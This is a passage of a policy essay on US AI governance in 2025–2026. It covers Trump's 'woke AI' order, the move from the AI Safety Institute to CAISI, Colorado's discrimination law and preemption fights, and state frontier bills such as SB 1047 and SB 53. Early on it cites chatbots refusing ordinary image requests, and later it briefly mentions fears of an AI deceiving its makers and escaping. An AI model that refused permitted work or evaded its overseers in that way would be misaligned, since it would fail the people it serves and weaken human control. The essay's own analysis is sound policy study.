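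The three examples in Trump's order are all things that AI products did. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no products, and two of the examples may well describe the same one, since Fox had reported a very similar refusal by Gemini. The order also doesn't mention Biden's order or any other equity provision. Trump had revoked Biden's order six months earlier, but he could still have blamed it for what the models did. His formal case against "woke AI" therefore doesn't depend on any government having written an equity provision for AI.

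At the signing, Trump told the audience, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). He also promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025).

The order is much narrower than the speech. It urges federal restraint in regulating how AI models work "in the private marketplace" and places no duties on developers that sell nothing to the government. Its indirect effect could be larger, because a company with one main model may prefer to change it for everyone instead of maintaining a separate version for the government.

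The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put both principles into every new solicitation or order for a large language model, and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. They must ask each vendor for the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, materials that help people use it, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question, the kinds of output its filters block, or the vendor's bias test results.

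If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and Trump's order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. But enforcement depends largely on what vendors report about themselves. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own systems and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies should amend only "to the extent practicable". By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own guidance on carrying out the memo. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

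When Vought restates the neutrality principle, he leaves out Trump's words "such as DEI", so a contract using his version would forbid a conservative slant as clearly as a progressive one. Agencies still have to follow Trump's order, so the omission may make little difference in practice.

The memo mostly doesn't affect frontier safety. Vought excluded agencies' work on general standards for testing AI, such as methods for "evaluating or red-teaming AI capabilities". That covers much of what the government's own frontier testers do, so the budget office kept the rules on ideology separate from frontier testing. The purchasing rules might help safety a little, because agencies receive model cards, which often describe the risks a developer has identified and what it did about them. Frontier safety rules require similar information. However, agencies receive the cards as customers and can't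 use them to stop a release.

The use of red-teaming to find bias also carries over, oddly, from Biden's order. Biden's frontier rule addressed equity only in its definition of red-teaming, which mentioned discriminatory outputs. One of Vought's optional questions is whether vendors use red-teaming to protect against "incidents of bias in generated output". He presumably meant a different kind of bias, but the technique is the same, and his example of a bias test, comparing a model's answers to pairs of political prompts, resembles how researchers test for racial bias.

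### What the Action Plan cut and what it kept

On the same day as the order, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of recommendations to federal agencies. One was for NIST to remove any mention of DEI, climate change or misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Ball had criticised that framework more than any other document in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, so the recommendation is a direct response to the kind of complaint he made.

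The White House was slightly careless in telling NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation. Georgetown University's CSET, a centre for research on technology and security, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. White House staff may have been relying on the framework's reputation. The mistake is modest evidence for the second step of the bundling claim, that opponents saw the bundle as partisan, because a document with a reputation for progressive politics can attract complaints about things it never included. The immediate stakes were low because the framework is voluntary, so a revision matters mainly to the agencies and state legislatures that cite it.

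The plan supports frontier safety much more than its language about "red tape" suggests. It says the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It calls for the government to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and to recruit leading AI researchers for this work. It also acknowledges that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to attack. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, listed the section on frontier testing first among the plan's promising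 recommendations.

To guard against biological weapons, the plan would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It asks for a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The requirements would apply to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI companies.

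The duty on frontier developers to report their training plans and test results did not return. In a passage about removing red tape, the plan says that Trump rescinded Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The passage doesn't describe the order in any other way or mention equity. The plan came out six months after the repeal, so this explanation may partly be hindsight. Even so, the White House released it at the height of its campaign against "woke AI", on the same day Trump signed an order on the subject, and could easily have called Biden's order "woke" too.

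The plan also combined cultural aims with frontier testing and gave NIST a large part in both. The body that tests whether models can help people make weapons must also check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. If cultural content makes safety work look partisan, Trump's plan risks making it look partisan to Democrats.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump's repeal had left the AI Safety Institute in place but without a presidential order behind it. In February 2025 there were fears of heavy staff cuts. Fortune (2025) wrote that such cuts would fit the administration's preference for innovation but would be hard to reconcile with what Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had said at his Senate confirmation hearing. He had praised NIST, which houses the institute, for its scientists and their understanding of AI.

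NIST changed the wording it used with partners before the institute itself changed. It ran a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations that worked with the institute on standards. In its original call for members, NIST asked for expertise in areas including "responsible AI" and described the goal as "safe and trustworthy AI". Its 2025 instructions to partners dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness". Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's demand to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April.

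These instructions are some of the best evidence for the bundling claim. An official who objected only to fairness could have deleted that phrase and left "AI safety" alone. Deleting both suggests that officials saw them as parts of one progressive vocabulary, as people who blame bundling would expect. But the officials may have objected to each separately, which would have produced the same document. The administration disliked equity language, and Vance had already made clear in Paris that he was tired of hearing about AI safety.

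On June 3, 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is strange, because the institute tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to limit anyone. His objection to "censorship" is related to the complaint about "woke AI", but he objected equally to regulation and said nothing about equity, fairness or DEI.

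The mission he set out combines old and new tasks. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. And it would defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which testing bodies don't usually do.

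The list of risks in the Department of Commerce statement omits bias. It also omits loss of control, which Biden's order had named alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The second omission helps explain why safety lost ground, because the fear that an AI might deceive its makers and escape has nothing to do with fairness. If Lutnick's staff left out loss of control on purpose, they probably thought it speculative, as the word "demonstrable" suggests. However, the list is only illustrative, and a month later the Action Plan gave CAISI a part in research on controlling AI systems.

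Close observers of the institute disagreed about what the change meant. ARI, which had campaigned for the institute, described the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion article that Harvard's Kennedy School excerpted, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

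So far the testing record supports the first reading, at least for weapons and cyberattacks. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. All of this testing still requires the companies' consent.

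Carvao's reading fits the consortium better. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from its name, said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and announced that it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The group's interruption was a real loss for frontier safety, though its subject had nothing to do with equity. NIST doesn't explain why the group stopped. The agreement that members now sign also includes a fixed public description of the consortium, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI instead of "safe and trustworthy" AI.

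The clean-up was incomplete. One of the renamed consortium's six groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, and it will look for ways to fix misinformation and other faults in language models so that intelligence analysts can rely on them. NIST was apparently willing to work on bias and misinformation when the customer was an intelligence agency.

Britain made a similar change without a campaign against "woke AI". Days after the Paris summit in February 2025, its government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute evidently had some work on bias to drop, so it had been less narrow than Nelson's comments to Albergotti suggested. The British government may have wanted to please Washington, and if so its decision isn't independent evidence. But ministers may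 also have lost interest in "safety" for reasons unrelated to American arguments about DEI, such as wanting to attract investment.

### Was "woke" a pretext?

Many critics reject the idea that safety suffered because of its association with fairness. Brookings describes the purchasing policy as "top-down" censorship, which Trump claimed to be ending. If the administration didn't want neutrality, perhaps it didn't care about "woke AI" either, and used the label as a pretext for removing safeguards that companies disliked.

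If officials cut safety measures only because they were grouped with fairness, they would have kept the safeguards once the equity content was removed. If "woke" was a pretext, they would have cut safeguards with or without equity content. The table sorts the main federal measures by subject and by whether they were binding on AI companies.

| Measure | Subject | Did it bind AI companies? | What the administration did |
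|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers | Frontier safety | It would have, under the proposed rule | Revoked the order behind it and did not replace it |
| Testing for cyber and weapons risks | Frontier safety | No | Kept it and signed up more companies |
| Research on controlling and understanding AI | Frontier safety | No | Recommended more of it |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Biological weapons | No, it applies to laboratories and suppliers | Called for enforcement |
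| Diversity references in the NIST framework | Equity | No | Told NIST to delete them |
| "AI fairness" in partner instructions | Equity | No | Dropped the phrase |
| "AI safety" in partner instructions and the institute's name | Safety | No | Dropped the phrase |

Neither account fits everything the administration did. It kept the testing, recommended more research and wanted stricter controls on synthetic DNA, which is hard to explain if it aimed to remove safeguards in general. But it also ended the reporting duty, which it could have kept while removing all the language about equity.

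Two separate preferences explain the pattern better. The administration opposed new duties on American AI companies, whatever their purpose, and it wanted equity language out of government, whether or not that language had any force. Its opposition to new duties ended the only binding rule on frontier safety, while the removal of equity language had little substantive effect on frontier safety.

The exception is the phrase "AI safety", which neither imposed a duty nor promised equity. Officials dropped it but continued much of the work it had described, so they seem to have considered the phrase itself a liability. One plausible reason is its association with fairness, and the bundling claim is strongest here. Another is its association with regulation and fears of a runaway AI, which fits Lutnick's statement better.

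Anyone who holds the pretext theory also has to explain why the White House was so open about its dislike of regulation. The Action Plan told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, and its past orders and settlements, for anything that might "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the plan didn't call its cases "woke" or give any cultural reason for reopening them.

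## Colorado's AI discrimination law and the fight over state rules

Unlike the frontier rule in Biden's order, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It put binding duties on private companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act never took effect, but it became the leading example for people who wanted Washington to stop states from regulating AI. Colorado is a good test of whether equity rules endangered frontier rules, because an attack on its law could spread to state safety laws with no equity content.

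### What the act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. These decisions concern education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Spreadsheets and chatbots that only answer questions are excluded unless someone uses them to help make one of these decisions.

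Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". They had to summarize the training data for business customers, disclose the system's known limitations, and explain how they had tested it for discrimination. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known customers.

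Businesses that used high-risk systems had more duties. They had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and tell people in advance that an AI system would play a part in the decision. Anyone turned down for a loan or a job could ask to correct wrong personal data and could appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Small developers had no such exemption, so a five-person start-up selling a hiring tool would have had the same duties as Google.

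Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it otherwise followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This supports Ball's complaint that states were turning NIST's voluntary document into a compliance standard. The act refers to the framework's "latest version", so if NIST had deleted the references to diversity, as Trump's Action Plan recommended, the edited text would have become part of Colorado's standard.

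The act didn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft or publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. It required frontier developers to tell people when they were talking to an AI, if that wasn't obvious. Its other rules applied to them, as to any other company, only if they sold or used a system for decisions such as screening job applicants.

### Why critics tie it to disparate impact

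The act defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, religion, disability or another protected characteristic. Critics object mainly to the words "or impact", which extend the definition to disparate impact. Supporters can reply that "unlawful" limits the definition to effects that other laws already forbid. But the act's duty of care applied to risks of discrimination, so a company would have had to look for unequal results before any court had ruled on whether they were unlawful.

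The definition also leaves out the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against the act in April 2026, arguing that both features violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

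To illustrate the argument about impact, suppose a hiring model recommends 30 percent of the men who apply and 20 percent of the women. The developer has to examine the results by sex to find out whether the gap is a legal risk, and may have to change the model because of sex to narrow it. The department's complaint, which Proskauer quotes, contends that the act therefore "effectively requires" companies to use race, sex and religion when they build a model. Supporters of the act would call the same work an ordinary check for discrimination. The department has a stronger case when it says that the act treats diversity efforts differently. The act plainly does, although the exemption covers only widening the pool, not choosing among the people in it.

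Federal officials also overstated their case when they said that laws like Colorado's force models to produce false results. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) describes an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra support. It predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were, and because the health system spends less on Black patients, it underestimated their needs. Correcting this made the algorithm better at identifying patients who needed support, and would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who got it. Reducing an unequal impact won't always improve accuracy, particularly where groups differ in what the model predicts, but nothing in the act required developers to make a model's answers less accurate.

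### How Colorado gave the law up

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. Five other prominent Colorado Democrats had similar concerns, including Senator Michael Bennet and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce it. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), they successfully pressed the legislature in 2025 to delay the act. The start date moved from February to June 30, 2026.

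On April 9, 2026, Musk's company xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. According to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, Weiser agreed that same day not to enforce the act for the time being, and the judge accepted both requests within hours. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, so the original would never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

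The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also ends the mandatory impact assessments. The remaining requirements mostly cover documentation, notice and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and Weiser scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for October 26, 2026. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold because of xAI's lawsuit.

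Colorado's politicians had been trying to weaken the act for two years, so the timing of its replacement is weak evidence that the federal government was responsible. The working group that negotiated the changes existed before Trump's order of December 2025. Loren Furman, who represented industry in the group as head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to that order, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*. Technology companies had warned that the act's requirements would lead firms to avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the act and its replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

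The lawsuit may well have made the legislature act faster. But the most important objections in Colorado were about cost and competition, and Democrats were raising them well before the Justice Department called the act "woke".

### The Senate's vote against a moratorium

Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of Trump's main budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 52 of them voted to remove it.

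Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to remove the moratorium. She had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, but abandoned the deal because she thought it would stop states from protecting children, creative artists and conservatives from large technology companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, also opposed the moratorium. So did Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, who objected to Washington overriding state law.

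The tally exaggerates Republican opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Still, if most Republican senators had come to see AI regulation as a Democratic project, blocking it in every state should have been an easy vote for them. The moratorium failed even though Colorado had enacted its law more than a year earlier.

### How Colorado became the leading example

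After that defeat, some supporters of preemption (federal law or action that overrides or blocks state law) emphasized ideology more. R Street argued that Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" could distract from a more serious threat, state laws that would regulate private companies directly, and gave Colorado as its main example. It also pointed to a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states, some of whom had tried to pass similar bills, and said the group had taken up a "DEI-infused agenda" from Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. R Street urged Congress and the administration to preempt such bills.

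R Street's complaint is about discrimination bills and mentions no frontier safety bill, but the moratorium it discusses would have paused state AI regulation generally. A legislator who accepted the argument about Colorado and voted for the moratorium would have been voting to block frontier safety laws too, perhaps without objecting to any of them. This is the most plausible way for an equity law to damage frontier safety, and it could happen even if no one confused equity laws with safety laws.

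Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made the ideological case more bluntly in a December 2025 social media post, calling state legislation against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling" and saying that AI models should "strive for the truth". Smith, who quotes the post, is a critic of Sacks and gives only fragments, but their wording closely matches that of the order Trump signed that month.

Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, names Colorado's act in its opening section and warns that the act could "force AI models to produce false results" (Arnold & Porter, 2026). According to Roll Call, the order also cites the act and its disparate impact standard as an example of state laws "requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models".

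### What the December 2025 order did

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits, money and regulators. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department got 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme for extending broadband. Agencies could also attach conditions to other grants, and a state could keep its money by agreeing not to enforce its law while the grant lasted. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how existing consumer protection law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

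The broadband threat covered only "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states had paid for building networks. That was still over $20 billion, nearly half the programme, according to POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the government has limited power to change conditions on money from a programme Congress set up.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for the evaluation (Jenner & Block, 2026), and its guidance on what makes a law "onerous" was also late, so it had no official list for deciding which states to cut off. The threat still had an effect in Republican-controlled Louisiana, where AI bills stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). In Democratic-controlled Colorado, Furman saw little reaction to the order.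 About 160 state legislators from both parties asked the Commerce Department to release the remaining money, according to Telecompetitor.

The federal government joined xAI's case against Colorado, and the FTC also targeted the state's act. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement saying that the act appeared to coerce companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives" and that federal law overrides it wherever the two conflict. But Colorado had already repealed the provision in question, according to News From The States' *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, told the site that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some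 supporters of preemption also doubted it would work.

By late November 2026, no court had ruled on either xAI's or the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Some Republicans also opposed the December order. Florida governor Ron DeSantis questioned whether an executive order could override state law and told legislators to continue with consumer protections. Todd Jones, who chairs the technology committee in Georgia's House, complained that Washington wanted to take away the states' power "yet at the same time fail to act", as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump wants states to back down on AI laws* (2026). Utah governor Spencer Cox also had concerns. The disagreement lasted all year, and in November 2026 the bipartisan National Governors Association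 asked Congress to let states keep regulating AI use in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Like Colorado, Texas has an AI law that forbids discrimination, but the Texas law, passed by a Republican legislature, applies only where a developer or user intends to discriminate. Under it, disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove intent. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told Roll Call that there was "a lot of disappointment" in Texas over the order. He thought the state's law fitted the administration's approach because it penalised demonstrable harm and didn't make companies "check these boxes" before operating. These Republicans were therefore willing to ban discrimination by AI, but they left out disparate impact and the paperwork. The comparison with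 Colorado doesn't show which of the two they objected to more.

### Did Colorado's act expose frontier laws?

Opponents of Colorado's act gave three main reasons, and they don't apply equally to frontier safety laws.

| Objection | Who raised it against Colorado's act | Would it apply to a frontier law with no equity provisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology: the act makes models reflect the state's political views | xAI, the Justice Department, the FTC and R Street | Hardly, if the law asks for safety plans and test results |
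| Patchwork: companies can't follow different rules in every state | xAI, the FTC and R Street | Yes |
| Cost to small businesses and start-ups | The Justice Department | Not much, if the law covers only the largest developers |

The same opponents often made more than one argument against the act. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports xAI's claim that the act would force it to redesign or retrain Grok to match Colorado's views on fairness. xAI also objected that the act could apply to a system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the company was based. The government argued in its complaint that the act imposes a "discriminatory ideology" and that its paperwork would fall hardest on small businesses and start-ups, as quoted by Prentzel (2026) in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI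 in effort to block Colorado*. xAI also said, in almost the same words as Polis, that state-by-state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition in an open market".

The objection that state laws form a patchwork is the most likely to hurt frontier laws, and it doesn't depend on equity. S&P Global cites a count of 145 AI-related laws enacted by states in 2025, though other counts are lower. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate doesn't rely on the idea that state laws are "woke". Nearly all of the gain is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

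Parts of the December order apply specifically to laws like Colorado's. The order's instruction to the FTC concerned changes to a model's "truthful outputs", which a frontier law that only requires safety plans and incident reports doesn't demand. But the Commerce Department also had to list laws that might make developers "disclose or report information" in violation of free speech or other constitutional rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*. Frontier safety rules consist largely of duties to disclose and report, so the administration could have listed them even if no state had ever passed a discrimination law.

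The attacks on particular frontier laws also left out equity. In early 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-page memo opposing a Republican's bill to make frontier developers publish safety and child protection plans. It called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", and Roll Call's account mentions no complaint about bias or diversity. According to S&P Global, a letter from Representatives Evans and Langworthy criticised New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, for making the state a "de facto national regulator", which is again the patchwork objection.

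Colorado's act gave supporters of preemption a more appealing argument than industry's costs, and it probably made the December order easier to defend to conservatives. It's much harder to show that the federal government would have left frontier laws alone without it. The House passed the moratorium months before Sacks's post and the order, and the White House opposed Utah's bill on other grounds. Colorado's act may even have drawn some of the attack away from frontier laws, since the Justice Department's case and the FTC's proposal both targeted a discrimination law.

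In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. Smith lists the framework's seven areas as child protection, safeguards for communities near AI infrastructure, copyright, free speech, innovation, workforce training and preemption. She criticises it for leaving out algorithmic discrimination, transparency, environmental effects and privacy protections for anyone but children. She considers the omission of discrimination ideological because the framework treats efforts to reduce bias as political interference.

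Smith's criticisms concern fairness and accountability. She doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which isn't one of the seven areas either. If the White House had objected only to equity, it could have asked Congress to override state discrimination laws and, in the same document, proposed a national rule for frontier developers. Serious negotiations over such a rule came later, with a House bill by a Republican and a Democrat.

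## Frontier safety bills with little or no equity content

If equity provisions turned Republicans against frontier safety rules, bills without such provisions should have met less resistance. Four state bills from 2024 to 2026 offer a rough test. All focus on catastrophic risk, and the little equity language they contain imposes no duties on AI developers.

| Bill | Sponsor's party | Equity language | Outcome |
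|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Democratic | A phrase about a public computing cluster | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Democratic | A word or two about the same cluster | Became law in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Democratic | None among its main duties | Became law at the end of 2025 |
| HB 286, Utah | Republican | None | Died in March 2026 without a final vote |

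Democrats sponsored the two bills that became law, and the only bill with a Republican sponsor failed in a legislature that Republicans control. These outcomes alone are weak evidence, since Democrats control the legislatures in California and New York. The opponents' reasons are more informative.

### Where equity appears in the texts

In both California bills, the equity language concerns CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that academics and others could use to train AI models without raising venture capital. According to the California Legislature's summary of an earlier version of SB 1047, the cluster's two aims were research into the safe deployment of large models and "fostering equitable innovation". SB 53 only sets up a consortium to design the cluster, and says the cluster should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". According to the Legislature,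 the consortium must report by January 1, 2027 and then dissolve, and the CalCompute provisions have no effect unless the state funds them.

"Equitable" here seems to refer mainly to who gets access to computing power. Developers have no obligations related to it, and legislators could have deleted CalCompute from either bill without changing the safety duties.

CalCompute is still a small example of bundling. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI risk, recounts the history of SB 1047 from the viewpoint of anonymous supporters and credits the idea for CalCompute to Economic Security Project Action. This progressive nonprofit sponsored the bill with the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group now called Encode. The blog guesses that the groups made "some kind of deal" to combine their wish lists.

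Some of the material around SB 1047 also mixed safety with equity, so a critic who wanted to call the bill "woke" could have quoted it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a quotation from current and former employees of AI companies that lists risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction.

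The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) contains no equity provisions for critics to attack. The word "equity" appears only where the bill excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of a catastrophic loss, and "discriminate" appears only in a ban on punishing whistleblowers. The bill also covers child protection, but Republicans often champion that cause themselves.

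New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 in its rules on safety plans and incident reports, according to *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic that compares the act with the other three bills.

### Why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a legal blog. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued companies for violations, while Biden's order had only required companies to report.

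OpenAI, Google, Meta, AI trade groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat and former Speaker of the House. Many opponents thought the bill would slow innovation or eventually reach smaller models that weren't dangerous. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown requirement would effectively destroy open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download their models. Pelosi cited Li in her statement. Astral Codex Ten calls Li's argument false and points out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's start-up.

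These complaints are about cost and technical design, and several of the people making them were prominent Democrats. Musk, one of the loudest critics of "woke AI", supported SB 1047, as did his company xAI. Less than two years later, xAI sued Colorado over a discrimination law it considered ideological. Musk evidently didn't see a frontier safety bill as ideological in the same way, which is some support for the claim's fifth step, that unbundled rules would have fared better. But he is an unusual case, because he had worried about AI risk for years and took advice on it from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

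Newsom's stated reason for the veto was nearly the opposite of the industry's objection. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also fall only on the biggest developers, so this can't have been his whole reason. Supporters of the vetoed bill suspect that he was returning favours to technology investors such as Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a 2021 recall campaign. They offer no direct evidence, and losing may have coloured their judgment.

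SB 53 had the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which is in the same network as the group that had proposed CalCompute. The bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose information about their models, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also gives legal protection to employees who report dangers. It drops the shutdown requirement and lets companies choose their own safety measures, as long as they follow the plans they publish. Most had already voluntarily promised to write such plans, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a press release for the later Utah bill.

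Companies were much friendlier to SB 53. Model Republic reports that Anthropic endorsed it and Meta called it a "positive step". OpenAI said it was "really pleased" with a provision that lets California accept a federal incident-reporting law in place of its own. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told Roll Call she was surprised how easily the law passed, although she said technology executives had still disliked its limits on them.

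The politics of SB 53 differed little from those of SB 1047. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists two sponsors for SB 53, both Democrats, and the bill kept the word "equitable". Newsom's office repeated the word when it announced the law, in a passage on CalCompute taken almost word for word from the bill (Governor of California (2025)). SB 53 imposed lighter duties, which explain the change in the companies' attitude far better than anything to do with equity. Just after the veto, Ball had suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asked whether audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules might pass separately. SB 53 contains the last two.

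Other things also changed that year. Newsom had appointed a board of advisers, including Li, on the day of the veto, and he may have wanted their work to lead to a law. Companies may also have preferred a mild state law to whatever California might pass next.

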